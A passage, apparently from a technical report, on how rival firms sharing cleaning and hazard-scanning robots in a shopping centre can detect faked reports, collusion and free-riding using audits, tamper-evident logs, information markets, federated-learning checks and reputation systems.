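| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.8% |

A robot that scans every ten minutes posts 144 reports a day. If D fakes half of them, auditing 5 per cent of reports has about a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one fake on the first day. If D fakes one in ten, it takes about four days to post 60 false reports.

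Auditing adds little message traffic. The centre's 20 robots post 2,880 reports a day, so a 5 per cent audit means 144 checks. If each check needs a request to two other robots and a reply from each, that adds 576 short messages a day. Finding the evidence is harder, because a camera or another robot must have seen the right stretch of floor at the right time. If the evidence settles only half of the checks, the chance of catching D falls from 64 to 40 per cent for 20 false reports, and from 95 to 78 per cent for 60.

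The auditor should choose which reports to check only after D has posted them. Otherwise, D could do the scans it expects to be checked and fake the rest. A single false report could come from a software fault, so the firms would still need a sequential test to judge D's whole record. Whether a 64 per cent chance of being caught deters D depends on the size of the fine.

Random audits are a poor defence against a rare but valuable lie. On the busiest day of the year, D could falsely report that a lift is out of order and send firm C's robots the long way round. A random audit of 5 per cent of reports would miss that lie 19 times out of 20. The firms could instead check every report that diverts a rival's robots or is connected with a theft or an accident. But D would have time to alter its records before anyone investigated a theft.

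### Records that D cannot rewrite

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that makes this kind of tampering detectable, designed for networks of computers run by organisations that may not trust one another. Each computer, or *node*, logs every message it sends and receives, and has a private key for signing messages. Other nodes can verify a signature but can't forge one.

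The log depends on a *hash function* H, which turns any data into a short code. Finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. Entry k in the log has a sequence number s<sub>k</sub>, a type t<sub>k</sub> (such as "sent" or "received") and some content c<sub>k</sub>. Its hash also includes the hash of the previous entry:

h<sub>k</sub> = H(h<sub>k−1</sub> ‖ s<sub>k</sub> ‖ t<sub>k</sub> ‖ H(c<sub>k</sub>))

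The symbol ‖ means joining the pieces of data end to end. Since each hash depends on the one before, changing an old entry changes every later hash.

When D's robot posts its noon report, it attaches a signed statement of s<sub>k</sub> and h<sub>k</sub>, called an *authenticator*. Firm A's robot stores the authenticator and returns a signed acknowledgement. If somebody steals from a shop at two o'clock and D then changes its noon entry, the new hashes won't match the authenticator that A holds. A can show the other firms the mismatch as proof of tampering. The acknowledgement prevents A from denying that it received the report.

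D might try to tell A that a corridor is clear and C that it is blocked, keeping a separate log for each. Each log would look normal by itself. PeerReview therefore gives each node a set of *witnesses*, which are other nodes that collect its authenticators from everyone it has dealt with. The witnesses regularly ask D for a single log that connects all of these authenticators, which D can't produce if it has kept two.

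The witnesses also check whether D's software ran correctly. Each witness has a copy of the program that D's robot is supposed to run, called the *reference implementation*. The witness starts this copy from a saved state, feeds it the inputs in D's log, and compares its outputs with the logged ones. The program must be *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. If it uses random numbers, D can log the generator's starting value so that the witness gets the same sequence. Any difference in the outputs then proves that D's robot departed from the program, though the cause could be a fault rather than cheating.

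If D refuses to answer, the witnesses can only suspect it, because a lost connection looks the same. The other nodes stop dealing with D until it responds. Under the system's assumptions, a node that follows the program can never be proved to have broken it. The tests for missed scans don't guarantee this.

### PeerReview's tests and costs

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on free-riders in a network where 100 computers, each with two witnesses, passed a video stream to one another. Without PeerReview, one computer could receive the whole stream and forward none of it. With PeerReview, the others stopped sending to a free-rider that refused to forward anything. A free-rider that forwarded data only when challenged still received most of the stream in time, but it had to send more traffic than if it had cooperated.

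In another test, three computers in an email system falsely denied having a stored file. Their witnesses exposed them after the first false answer. The computer that had stored the file and the one that asked for it were never online at the same time, so the proof came entirely from the logs.

The overhead depends mainly on the number of witnesses. In the email system, five witnesses per computer raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. With two witnesses per file server, each server could handle only about a third as many requests, because it also had to replay the logs of two others. Postponing the audits let the servers run at almost full speed during short bursts.

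To guarantee detection, each node or at least one of its witnesses must be honest. If a share φ of N nodes may be dishonest, this requires φN witnesses per node, rounded up. However, far fewer are enough if the firms choose witnesses at random and accept a small risk. All ψ witnesses of a given node are dishonest with probability of about φ<sup>ψ</sup>. To keep the probability that this happens to any of the N nodes below P<sub>f</sub>, the number of witnesses must be at least

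ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P<sub>f</sub>)<sup>1/N</sup>) / ln φ

With 1,000 nodes, a fifth of them dishonest, and a 1 per cent risk, each node needs 8 witnesses instead of 200.

For the shopping centre, choosing witnesses by firm would work better. If D can persuade at most one other firm to help it, two witnesses from two different rivals are enough, because at least one will be honest. But an honest witness must also replay D's log. If Firm A does this, it pays for the computing time, while all four of D's rivals benefit. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025), which concerns a decentralised storage network, criticises earlier analyses for assuming that most participants are "naively honest", without explaining why self-interested ones would follow the rules.

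D would also have to let competitors see its logs and software. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel acknowledged in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that business rivals may be reluctant to share such information.

### Lies about the physical world

PeerReview can't check whether a robot's sensor readings are true. Haeberlen and colleagues gave the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The other nodes couldn't detect the false report from the station's log, so they would need data from a second station nearby or a satellite image.

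Suppose D's program posts "all clear" whenever the scanner finds nothing. D switches the scanner off and logs an invented empty scan. A witness runs the reference implementation on that scan and also gets "all clear", so D's report appears correct. PeerReview would catch D only if it made a mistake, such as posting a report without inventing a scan to go with it.

The system also can't enforce a duty that isn't in the rules. If a storage network doesn't require its users to contribute space, a user who contributes none breaks no rule. The firms would need to write the agreed number of scans into the reference implementation before a witness could detect a shortfall.

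*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts PeerReview to robots by adding two small chips to each one. One chip sits between the sensors and the main computer and keeps a hash chain of every reading. The other does the same for motor commands and radio messages. The chips run fixed programs, so an attacker who takes over the main computer can't alter what they record. Other robots replay the log as in PeerReview, but they can also check that the inputs came from the sensors and that the robot carried out the logged commands.

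Each robot must regularly get tokens from other robots whose audits it has passed. If f is the largest number of dishonest robots the system should withstand, a robot needs f + 1 valid tokens, so at least one must come from an honest robot. A robot with too few goes into a safe mode, which may mean switching off its motors. As with lying monitors, the firms would have to allow for all four of D's robots colluding, so f would be 4.

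In a simulation of 25 robots travelling to a common destination, one robot sent false positions for the others, which kept them away from the destination. With RoboRebound running, that robot failed its audits and was soon disabled, and the rest arrived almost as usual. RoboRebound's chips cost about €3.16 each, and their programs had only 106 and 145 lines of code. Gandhi and colleagues tested these programs on real chips but simulated the attack.

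RoboRebound wasn't designed for rival owners. It assumes that attackers have no time to alter a robot's hardware, but D owns its robots and can take them apart at night. All the robots also share a master key, which their owner is supposed to keep safe. In the shopping centre, the landlord or another neutral party would have to hold the key and seal the chips. The cheap chips would have difficulty handling the large amounts of data from a laser scanner, so a hazard scanner might need more complex chips.

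Even a perfect chip certifies only what the sensor measured. If D puts a cap over the camera, the chip will record a dark picture. The reference implementation could reject dark pictures, but D might then put a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens.

### Markets for information

When nobody can verify a robot's sensor, the only check left is to compare its report with those of other robots. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of 25 robots that carried items from a source to a depot. The robots had no satellite positioning and estimated their location from their own movements, so their errors grew as they travelled. They corrected these errors by giving one another directions.

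When every robot was honest, each made about 20 round trips on average. One saboteur that gave directions rotated by 90 degrees roughly halved the number of items the other 24 collected. The saboteur kept the correct directions and did better than the others.

The researchers first made the robots sceptical, so that each used new directions only if they resembled its own estimate or if two different robots sent similar ones. This almost completely neutralised a single saboteur. But even without a saboteur, sceptical robots collected fewer items than trusting ones, because they waited for confirmation while their errors grew.

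The researchers also created a market in which robots buy directions from one another. The simulated payments run on a *blockchain*, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. A robot that delivers an item keeps half of the reward, and the other half goes to the robots that sold it directions on that trip. Each sale earns a share in proportion to the number of sales with similar directions, meaning those that differ by less than 30 degrees.

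When one of the 25 robots was a saboteur, its median share of the total wealth was about 3 per cent, compared with slightly over 4 per cent for an honest robot. The gap narrowed as the number of saboteurs grew, so the researchers added a *stake*. Each seller had to deposit 0.04 tokens per sale, and the program later divided all the deposits among the sellers in the same way as the reward. A seller whose directions matched nobody else's would usually get back less than it had deposited.

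With five saboteurs among the 25 robots, honest robots grew steadily richer while the saboteurs' wealth stayed close to zero. The saboteurs still earned more from carrying items than they lost in stakes. With three saboteurs, the group as a whole collected significantly more items with the market than with scepticism alone. With one saboteur, the market brought no apparent benefit because scepticism was already enough.

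This market cannot distinguish a liar from an honest robot with a bad sensor. When there were no saboteurs, honest robots with larger navigation errors tended to be poorer (the correlation between error and wealth was −0.54). That is useful if the aim is to pay for accurate information, but it makes a low balance poor evidence of cheating. Saboteurs that rotated their directions by less than 30 degrees escaped the penalty and slightly reduced the group's performance.

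The simulated robots were points that moved across an open plane and could not collide. Van Calck and colleagues wrote a working payment program for a real blockchain, but they did not test the market on physical robots. They also assumed that saboteurs were a minority.

### When the liars agree

An example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose a delivery earns 1 token, and ten robots sold directions for the trip, each staking 0.04 tokens. The sellers divide 0.5 tokens of reward and 0.4 tokens of returned stakes. The example also assumes each sale counts itself among the similar ones. The table shows what each seller gains or loses.

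| Sellers | Each honest seller | Each liar |
|---|---|---|
| 9 honest, 1 liar | +0.059 | −0.029 |
| 4 honest, 6 liars who all disagree | +0.124 | +0.001 |
| 4 honest, 6 liars who agree | +0.029 | +0.064 |
| 2 honest, 8 liars who agree | −0.014 | +0.066 |

The payment rule rewards the largest group of sellers that agrees, whether or not it is right. Six liars who each point in a different direction earn almost nothing, even though they outnumber the honest sellers. If they agree on one wrong direction, each earns more than twice as much as an honest seller. With eight liars, the honest sellers lose money.

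Robots that lie can succeed by outnumbering the honest robots nearby, even if they are a minority in the whole building. In a thesis, Cerri (2023) pointed out that the market's protection fails when colluding robots share the same bad information locally, and proposed adding a reputation system that covers the whole swarm.

Suppose the firms settle a disputed hazard report by asking five of the 20 robots at random. If only firm D's four robots lie, they form a majority of the five about 3 per cent of the time. If firm E's four robots also lie, this rises to about 30 per cent. Asking one robot from each firm is safer, because D and E then have only two of the five votes and need a third firm to join them to get a majority.

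Lies about hazards are also more likely to match than lies about directions. A hazard report is yes or no, so all the liars give the same wrong answer without planning it, whereas robots lying about a direction have many wrong answers to choose from.

Idle robots can agree with honest ones in the same way. If a stretch of floor is clear 99 per cent of the time, a robot that never scans and always reports "all clear" will match the honest robots that often. A market that pays for agreement would pay it almost as much as a robot that scans. The firms could reduce this problem by using test hazards like the marked mats, or by paying much more for a confirmed hazard than for an "all clear".

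Robots from different owners must also reach a decision that all of them accept. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) proposes that robots from different stakeholders jointly supply a blockchain with information. Every robot must reach the same answer despite unreliable communication and attempts at manipulation, and the paper argues that the usual methods for robot swarms don't achieve this. According to Haeberlen and colleagues, general methods for reaching agreement among computers work only if fewer than a third of the computers are dishonest. A group of 20 robots can therefore tolerate up to six liars, so these methods would still work if all four of D's robots lied, but not if all of D's and E's did.

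PeerReview needs only one honest witness because anyone can verify the proof that the witness finds. A robot that truthfully reports a spill has no such proof. If most of the other robots deny the spill, the firms need evidence from outside the group, such as security camera footage or a report from a person who goes to look.

### Empty contributions to a shared model

The five firms might also train a hazard detector together. In *federated learning*, firms can do this without handing over their pictures. A coordinator sends each firm the current model, which consists of a long list of numbers called parameters. Each firm trains the model on its own pictures and returns only the changes to the parameters. The coordinator averages these changes and sends out the new model:

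w<sub>t+1</sub> = w<sub>t</sub> + (Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>n</sub>)/n

Here w<sub>t</sub> is the model in round t, Δ<sub>i</sub> is the change from firm i, and n is the number of firms. If D returns a change of zero, it can skip collecting pictures and training on them, but it still receives the new model. If the other four firms' changes are similar, the model improves by only about four-fifths as much in that round.

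*Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (2024) gives some reason to think that firms would contribute properly. In its game-theoretic model, competing firms do best by contributing all the information they have. The firm with less information always gains from joining, which the paper calls free-riding even though that firm contributes all it has. The firm with more information may refuse to join if competition is intense or if the information gap is large. A payment from the less-informed firm can persuade it to join only when competition is at an intermediate level. The result is theoretical, and a real firm that found data collection expensive could still send an empty update.

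The coordinator can immediately spot a change of exactly zero, so D might send random numbers instead. But in a model with a million parameters, a random change is almost at right angles to any other given change (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.001). If the honest firms' changes point in broadly similar directions, the random one stands out.

D can do better by returning the difference between the current model and the previous one, both of which it received, as if that were its own work. This difference is likely to point in a useful direction because it is the average of everyone's contributions in the last round. The coordinator can look for copies of it, but D can disguise its copy by adding a little random noise.

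A stronger check is to test the new model on a separate set of labelled pictures, with and without D's change. If D's contributions make no difference over many rounds, D may be sending nothing of value. But an honest firm's contributions would also make no difference if its robots photographed the same floors as firm A's. If firm E's robots work only at night, E's changes may look unlike everyone else's and even make the model worse on daytime pictures. A coordinator that rejected unusual changes would lose the data on night-time hazards that only E can provide.

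D can also train on a few hundred pictures and claim to have used 10,000. The resulting change is genuine, and the coordinator can't easily tell from it how many pictures D used. This matters most if the firms weight or pay for each contribution by the number of pictures claimed. An auditor could ask to see a random sample of the pictures, but the firms chose federated learning to avoid having to show them.

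Privacy protection can make even the simplest checks impossible. An individual firm's change can reveal information about its data, so some systems encrypt the changes and let the coordinator learn only their total. The coordinator then can't see that D's change was zero. It could test whether the shared model is improving more slowly than expected, but that would not show which firm was responsible.

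## When do reputations and shared blacklists find the cheat, and when do they mislead?

A single audit covers one report, but firms can keep the results of many checks as a record of each machine's past conduct, or *reputation*, and use it to decide how to treat that machine. Firm A's robot can use its own record to treat B's robot as B's robot has treated it, which game theorists call direct reciprocity. If the firms pool their records, A's robot also considers how B's robot has treated everyone else, which is indirect reciprocity. A shared blacklist is the crudest pooled record, because a machine is either on it or not.

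First-hand records build up slowly in a busy building. Suppose rivals' 16 robots together ask B's robot for help twice a day, and each is equally likely to ask, so any one of them asks about once every eight days. If an honest robot agrees 95 per cent of the time and a cheat 60 per cent, the earlier test for missed scans needs about 8 observations to find a cheat. One robot would need 64 days to collect them, but if all 16 pooled their records, they would have enough in four. A visitor's robot that comes once a year might never meet the same machine twice. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* gives similar reasons why direct reciprocity becomes impractical in larger groups, including limited memory and misread behaviour.

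### First-hand records

Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, simulated 100 software agents that each had 500 packages to deliver from one depot. An agent about to leave the depot could carry another's package at little extra cost. Selfish agents asked for this help but never gave it. Reciprocating agents agreed with probability

1 / (1 + exp((C − βC<sub>avg</sub> − B)/τ))

Here C is the extra cost of helping, C<sub>avg</sub> is the average cost of the helper's own tasks, and B is the balance, which is what the helper has saved through the other agent's help minus what it has spent helping that agent. The constant β sets how generous the helper is to strangers, and τ sets how sharply it responds to the balance.

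Suppose a robot's own tasks cost 4 on average, β is 0.5 and τ is 0.75. Half of the time, it agrees to a stranger's request that costs 2. If it helps once and gets nothing back, the balance falls to −2 and the chance that it agrees again drops to about 6.5 per cent. If the other robot's help had instead brought the balance to +2, the chance would be about 93.5 per cent.

With β at 0.5, the reciprocating agents did better than the selfish ones until about 80 per cent of the population was selfish. With β at 2, the selfish agents did better in every mix, because each could exploit the initial generosity of many strangers in turn. Sen then let the generous agents add up the balances all the others reported. This sharply reduced what selfish agents could gain, as long as everyone reported honestly.

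In *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, by Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, simulated agents considered both how helpful the agent asking for help had been and how helpful the population was as a whole. Helpful agents could then limit how much others exploited them, but only after enough interactions.

### Inferring a robot's type from a few observations

A sum of balances treats every refusal alike. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player that tries to infer why another player refused. Their Bayesian Reciprocator considers three types: selfish players, which value only their own payoff; altruists, which value everyone's payoff equally; and reciprocators like itself. It values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by the probability that this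 player is also a reciprocator:

U<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> B<sub>ij</sub>R<sub>j</sub>

R is a payoff, and B<sub>ij</sub> is player i's estimate of the probability that player j is a reciprocator. This estimate starts at 50 per cent, and the other types share the remaining probability equally. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, the reciprocator helps whenever its estimate is above one-third.

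After each action it observes, the player updates its estimates using *Bayes' rule*. It multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that this type would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The table shows the estimates after one observation, assuming that players accidentally do the opposite of what they intend 2 per cent of the time.

| What the robot did | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
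|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing observed yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Helped a stranger | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| Refused a stranger | 4% | 94% | 2% |
| Refused a robot known to be selfish | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Helped a robot known to be selfish | 4% | 2% | 94% |

One refusal can therefore raise or lower a robot's reputation, depending on whom it refused. A refusal also does less damage to a robot with a long record. If the estimates for a robot were already 99 per cent reciprocator and half a per cent for each other type, refusing a stranger would lower the reciprocator estimate only to about 80 per cent. A new robot with an early fault has no long record to limit the damage to its reputation.

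Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the learning in a group of four reciprocators, three selfish players and three altruists. No pair met more than once, but everyone saw every interaction. The reciprocators quickly learned each player's type. Watching others also helped them separate altruists from reciprocators, because altruists kept helping players that everyone knew to be selfish.

The researchers then let the mix evolve in populations of 10, where players tended to copy types that earned more. Everyone saw each interaction with probability ω, and otherwise only the players involved saw it. When ω was low, selfish players were the most common because refusing help had no consequences. As ω rose, reciprocators took over and the population's payoffs jumped. When interactions were private but pairs met repeatedly, reciprocators became the most common type once each pair interacted at least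 three times. They also did well in populations of 100 playing the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Mistakes in perceiving actions did more damage than mistakes in carrying them out. With enough interactions visible to all, cooperation survived even when players did something unintended more than 20 per cent of the time. But selfish players won once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of actions, even when every interaction was visible to all. Each player assumes that the others saw what it saw, so a misperception also leads it to misjudge their later actions. A camera in a crowded corridor could easily misidentify which robot blocked the other that often.

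The design would need changes before the five firms could use it. A reciprocator stops helping any robot it identifies as an altruist, so a robot that warned everybody about spills, including cheats, could lose the others' help. The simulated players also kept one type for a whole generation, whereas a firm can change its robots' software overnight. And if different groups of robots see different interactions, each robot may have to track a separate set of beliefs for every group, and 20 robots could form about a million groups.

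### A refusal in the service corridor

Suppose firm A reports that B's robot refused to pull into a side bay to let A's robot pass, and B replies that a pallet was blocking the bay. The firms should check whether the bay was blocked before they change B's record, because B's robot did not refuse if it had nowhere to go. A camera or firm C's robot may have recorded the bay at the time. If there is no recording, the firms could list the report as disputed and give it little or no weight, but still count how often B offers an excuse that nobody can check.

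Now suppose C's robot saw that the bay was empty. Under *image scoring*, the simplest kind of pooled record, a robot gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing, so B loses a point no matter what A's robot had done before.

But A's robot may have been free-riding for weeks, and the firms may have agreed to refuse favours to free-riders until they start doing their share again. In that case, B's robot lost a point for following the agreement. If the score of B's robot is now low, C's robot refuses to help it and loses a point too. B's robot would have protected its score by helping the free-rider. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this the "Achilles heel" of image scoring.

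The economist Robert Sugden's *standing* rule avoids the problem. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains, everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help somebody else in good standing. A stricter rule, *judging*, also penalises a robot for helping another in bad standing.

| What B's robot does | Standing of A's robot | Image scoring | Standing rule | Judging rule |
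|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls over | Good | Gains a point | No penalty | No penalty |
| Refuses | Good | Loses a point | Loses standing | Loses standing |
| Pulls over | Bad | Gains a point | No penalty | Loses standing |
| Refuses | Bad | Loses a point | No penalty | No penalty |

In the simulations in *A Dominant Social Comparison Heuristic Unites Alternative Mechanisms*, standing and judging both produced more cooperation than image scoring, reaching more than 90 per cent when the helper gave up a tenth of what the recipient gained. Standing is probably the better choice for the shopping centre, since judging would punish a robot for warning a free-rider about a spill.

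The record should show that A's robot was already in bad standing when B's robot refused, so that B cannot find an excuse afterwards. The firms should also limit what a robot may refuse. It could refuse to give up its place in a lift queue or to carry a parcel, but it must still avoid collisions and let people out of a fire exit, whoever owns the other robot.

The standing rule works best if all the firms use the same record. If C hasn't heard that A's robot is in bad standing, C will treat B's justified refusal as misconduct and refuse to help B. E, which thinks well of B, then marks down C. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* describes how such disagreements can cascade into bad reputations and eventual defection. The firms could prevent many of these disagreements by publishing every change of standing with its time and reason. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize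 indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes graded reputations instead of a plain "good" or "bad", so that one mistaken report would lower a robot's grade slightly without making everyone refuse to help it.

### A rival's malicious accusation

A shared record gives rivals a new way to harm each other through false reports. Firm A may gain customers if firm B's deliveries run late, even if A gets nothing directly from B's robots. Theodorakopoulos and Baras (2008), in *Game Theoretic Modeling of Malicious Users in Collaborative Networks*, distinguished selfish users, who want good service for themselves, from malicious users, whose payoff is exactly what their neighbours lose. A competing firm could have both motives.

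Sen had selfish agents lie when asked about an agent that had helped them. They reversed the sign of the balance they reported, so the agents that had helped them most got the worst reports. A few liars made little difference, but once liars made up more than about half of the population, the reciprocating agents believed so many bad reports about one another that they stopped cooperating and delivered all their packages themselves.

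With only five firms, one liar can do much more damage. Suppose C, D and E report balances of +10, +8 and +12 with B, and A falsely reports −40. The total is −10, so B looks like a free-rider. The firms could use the median instead, which is +9. But if D also falsely reported −40, the median would fall to −15.

It would be safer to require evidence with every accusation, such as B's signed messages or footage from a camera that A doesn't control. The firms could also keep a separate record of how often each firm's accusations turn out to be true. If A faces a penalty whenever the evidence disproves one of its accusations, it has less reason to invent one. The penalty shouldn't apply to accusations that are merely unproved, or honest firms would hesitate to report what only their own robots saw.

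### Praise within one firm's fleet

False praise was more effective than false accusation in Sen's simulations. When the selfish agents also vouched for one another, they overwhelmed the reciprocating agents once they made up more than 20 per cent of the population. The reciprocating agents ended up doing about 75 per cent more work than if they had never helped anyone. Firm D owns four of the 20 robots in the shopping centre, exactly 20 per cent, and can program them to give one another perfect reports.

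The firms can ignore what robots in the same fleet report about one another and give each firm one vote, as they could with monitors that lie about movement. These rules don't stop firms from colluding, for example if D and E agree to praise each other's robots.

Sen's own remedy was to count only the opinions of agents that had left the listener better off. In one test where half of the agents were colluding liars, the reciprocating agents finished in about 1,630 units of time on average, while the liars took 1,944. The liars gained very little by lying, since an agent that delivered everything itself would have needed about 2,000.

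The remedy takes time to work, because a newcomer hasn't yet learned whom to believe. The liars did slightly better when each agent had only a few packages to deliver, but the reciprocating agents pulled ahead once each had more than about 100. A large population also helps the liars. In a population of 500, they did better even with 500 packages each, because each liar could get a little help from many different agents.

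Sen assumed that helpful agents are also honest, but rival firms might not be. A could help B's robots every day and still lie about them just before the landlord chooses a new delivery contractor. Sen pointed out that an agent might even criticise a helpful partner to keep that partner's help for itself, and suggested that agents learn about each other's honesty and helpfulness separately.

### A cheat that returns under a new identity

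A bad reputation is useless if D can discard it by re-registering its robots. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem using a prisoner's dilemma between randomly matched players. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can see each name's past conduct, but players can freely take new names.

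If names are permanent, players can deter cheating by defecting against a cheat for just one period and then forgiving it. But a cheat that can freely change its name comes back as a newcomer. Established players can deter this by sometimes defecting against newcomers while the newcomers cooperate.

Suppose 10 per cent of players leave each period and new ones replace them. A player that cheats now gains 1. With probability 0.9, it is still there in the next period, when it would have to return as a newcomer. When dues are payable, this costs it 2 if it meets an established player. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the 1 it could have gained by collecting dues. Since about 10 per cent of the players are newcomers, the average loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 1.9. If players collect dues with probability q, cheating doesn't pay as long as

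0.9 × q × 1.9 ≥ 1

so q must be at least 0.58. Over an average stay of ten periods, these dues cost each player about 0.53 of the 10 it would earn with full cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than treating newcomers worse at first. This includes honest newcomers, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. In the shopping centre, a new firm's robots might wait longer for lifts in their first weeks.

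An entry fee can replace the dues. If D saves 0.4 units a day by skipping scans, as in the earlier example, and the firms take 20 days to catch it, D gains 8, so a new identity must cost at least 8. But a firm with a one-week contract earns only 14 from the scanning scheme, so the fee would take more than half of that and might keep the firm out. Friedman and Resnick also found that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats excludes honest players with less to gain. A returnable deposit is fairer to short-stay firms, but somebody must decide when to keep it.

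Their preferred solution is an identity that each participant can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who is applying and that they have not had one before, then cryptographically signs the new name without seeing it. Other participants can verify the signature, but nobody can link the name to its owner. This could suit shoppers who send their own robots to the centre.

For the five firms, the landlord could tie each robot's identity to the company in the lease. D might still apply through a new subsidiary, so the landlord would need to ask who owns each applicant.

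### One robot's fault and the rest of the fleet

The firms also have to decide whether to keep a reputation for each robot or for each fleet. Suppose three of B's robots complete 95 per cent of their scans and the fourth, with a broken scanner, completes 60 per cent. The fleet's average is about 86 per cent. If the firms require 90 per cent from each fleet, all four of B's robots fail because of one broken part. With a separate record for each robot, the firms would identify the faulty one after about 8 checks and leave the others alone.

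Firms take much longer to detect a policy that affects the whole fleet if they keep a separate record for each robot. If D sets all four robots to complete only 90 per cent of their tasks, the earlier test needs about 200 checks to detect it. At one check per robot per day, that takes 200 days with separate records, but only 50 if the firms pool the four records.

| Record kept for | What it finds best | What can go wrong |
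|---|---|---|
| One machine | A broken sensor or motor | The operator replaces the machine and starts afresh |
| A software version | A bad update, even across several firms | The operator renames the version or changes its settings |
| The firm | A policy of skipping work or ignoring warnings | Honest machines suffer for one robot's fault |

The firms could keep all three records and compare them. If one robot's record falls while the other three stay steady, they should inspect that robot. If all four fall on the day of an update, they should suspect the software. But if C's robots run the same version without trouble, D's settings are the more likely cause. The firms should also link the records, so that a repaired or updated robot gets a fresh test while the old history stays with its operator.

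A firm's record should depend more on how it responds to faults it knows about than on whether its machines break. The camera that firm E left dirty for a month would count against E, but a scanner that firm B repairs within a day should hardly count against B.

Little direct evidence shows which record works best. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* is the closest of the studies cited here, although it doesn't compare machines with their owners. In its model, moderate standards of assessment sustained cooperation, but relaxed standards failed to when payoffs were low.

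### Exclusion, appeal and return

Exclusion is the strongest penalty a reputation can lead to, and it works only if the firms can withhold a benefit from one machine at a time. In a model by Theodorakopoulos and Baras, each user must cooperate with all its neighbours or none. It cooperates if the average share of the time it expects them to cooperate is greater than what it gives up by cooperating, divided by the benefit. If that ratio is one-half and three of four neighbours always cooperate, the average is at least 75 per cent, so the user keeps cooperating and the fourth neighbour can defect forever and still benefit. In another version of the model, a user that discovers a malicious neighbour can cut the link to it.

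The five firms could similarly require a login for the hazard map and block D's, but a robot that doesn't know about a spill may skid into a shopper. It would be safer to keep sending D the warnings and instead take away conveniences such as lift priority, charging slots and use of the loading bay at busy times.

The penalty doesn't have to last long if the firms detect cheating reliably. Suppose D gained 8 by skipping scans for 20 days, and it loses 2 for each day without its privileges. Four days would cancel the gain, or eight if the firms catch only half of such cheats. Permanent expulsion goes far beyond this, and it would be disastrous for a firm that turned out to be honest.

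Heavier penalties should require stronger evidence. The firms could respond to one failed check with a notice and an inspection, and to a failed sequential test by withdrawing lift priority for a few days. They might suspend a robot that fails again after a repair, or every robot that runs a faulty software version. To expel a firm, they would need evidence that its managers had ordered the cheating or knowingly let it continue.

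Savarimuthu, Purvis and colleagues simulated 100 file-sharing agents in *An agent-based simulation for restricting exploitation in electronic societies through social mechanisms*. Each agent tolerated a set number of refusals, between 1 and 10, before leaving its group. Agents also told one another who had shared and who hadn't, and the researchers assumed that they never lied. The sharers tended to move into better groups, which the free-riders had difficulty joining.

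An appeal is most useful if it brings in new evidence. In the earlier example with 2,000 robots, one finding in six was wrong. A second, independent test with the same error rates would confirm about 90 of the 95 flagged free-riders and, on average, 0.2 of the 19 flagged honest robots, so fewer than one confirmed finding in 400 would be wrong. But if a broken network link caused the first failure, a second test over the same link could repeat the error.

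B must therefore be able to see the evidence and offer its own, such as a repair log or footage of the pallet. The person who decides the appeal should not work for any of the five firms, since B's competitors gain if B loses. The firms could suspend minor penalties until the appeal is decided, but they should still keep an unsafe robot off the floor.

Excluded machines also need a way to be readmitted, or their operators stand to gain more by giving them new identities than by repairing them. The agents in Savarimuthu and colleagues' simulation stored the reports they heard on a board of limited length, so new reports gradually replaced old ones. In an earlier system described in the paper, an expelled agent could join another group if that group's monitor accepted its record.

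A firm expelled from the only shopping centre in town has no other group to join. The firms could instead let D's repaired robot return on trial. At the error rates used earlier, the test would clear an honest robot after about 9 checks. The firms should keep the old finding on file for a fixed period, so that a second offence brings a heavier penalty than the first.

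## How much monitoring is worth paying for, and who pays?

Clearing a repaired robot takes about nine checks, and each one uses somebody's battery charge, computing or staff time. The firms therefore want to check as little as possible while still making cheating unprofitable for D.

Suppose a false report saves D 1 unit, the cost of a real scan, and the firms check each report with probability q. If they catch a false report, D must do the scan after all and pay a fine F. A false report then gains D 1 with probability 1 − q and loses it F with probability q, so cheating doesn't pay if

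F > (1 − q)/q

If the firms check 5 per cent of reports, the fine must be more than 19 times what D saves. The table assumes a check costs a fifth as much as a scan.

| Share of reports the firms check | Fine must exceed | Cost of checking, per report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 |

In the earlier example, a skipped scan saves D 1 but costs the five firms 3 in lost benefit, a net loss of 2. Checking 5 per cent of reports is worthwhile if it prevents at least one false report in every 200 reports. Checking every report is worthwhile only if more than one in ten would otherwise be false. Checking a smaller sample and imposing a larger fine would prevent as many false reports at a lower cost.

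Only conclusive checks count towards q, so if half the checks in a 5 per cent sample are inconclusive, the fine must exceed 39.

### How false accusations limit the fine

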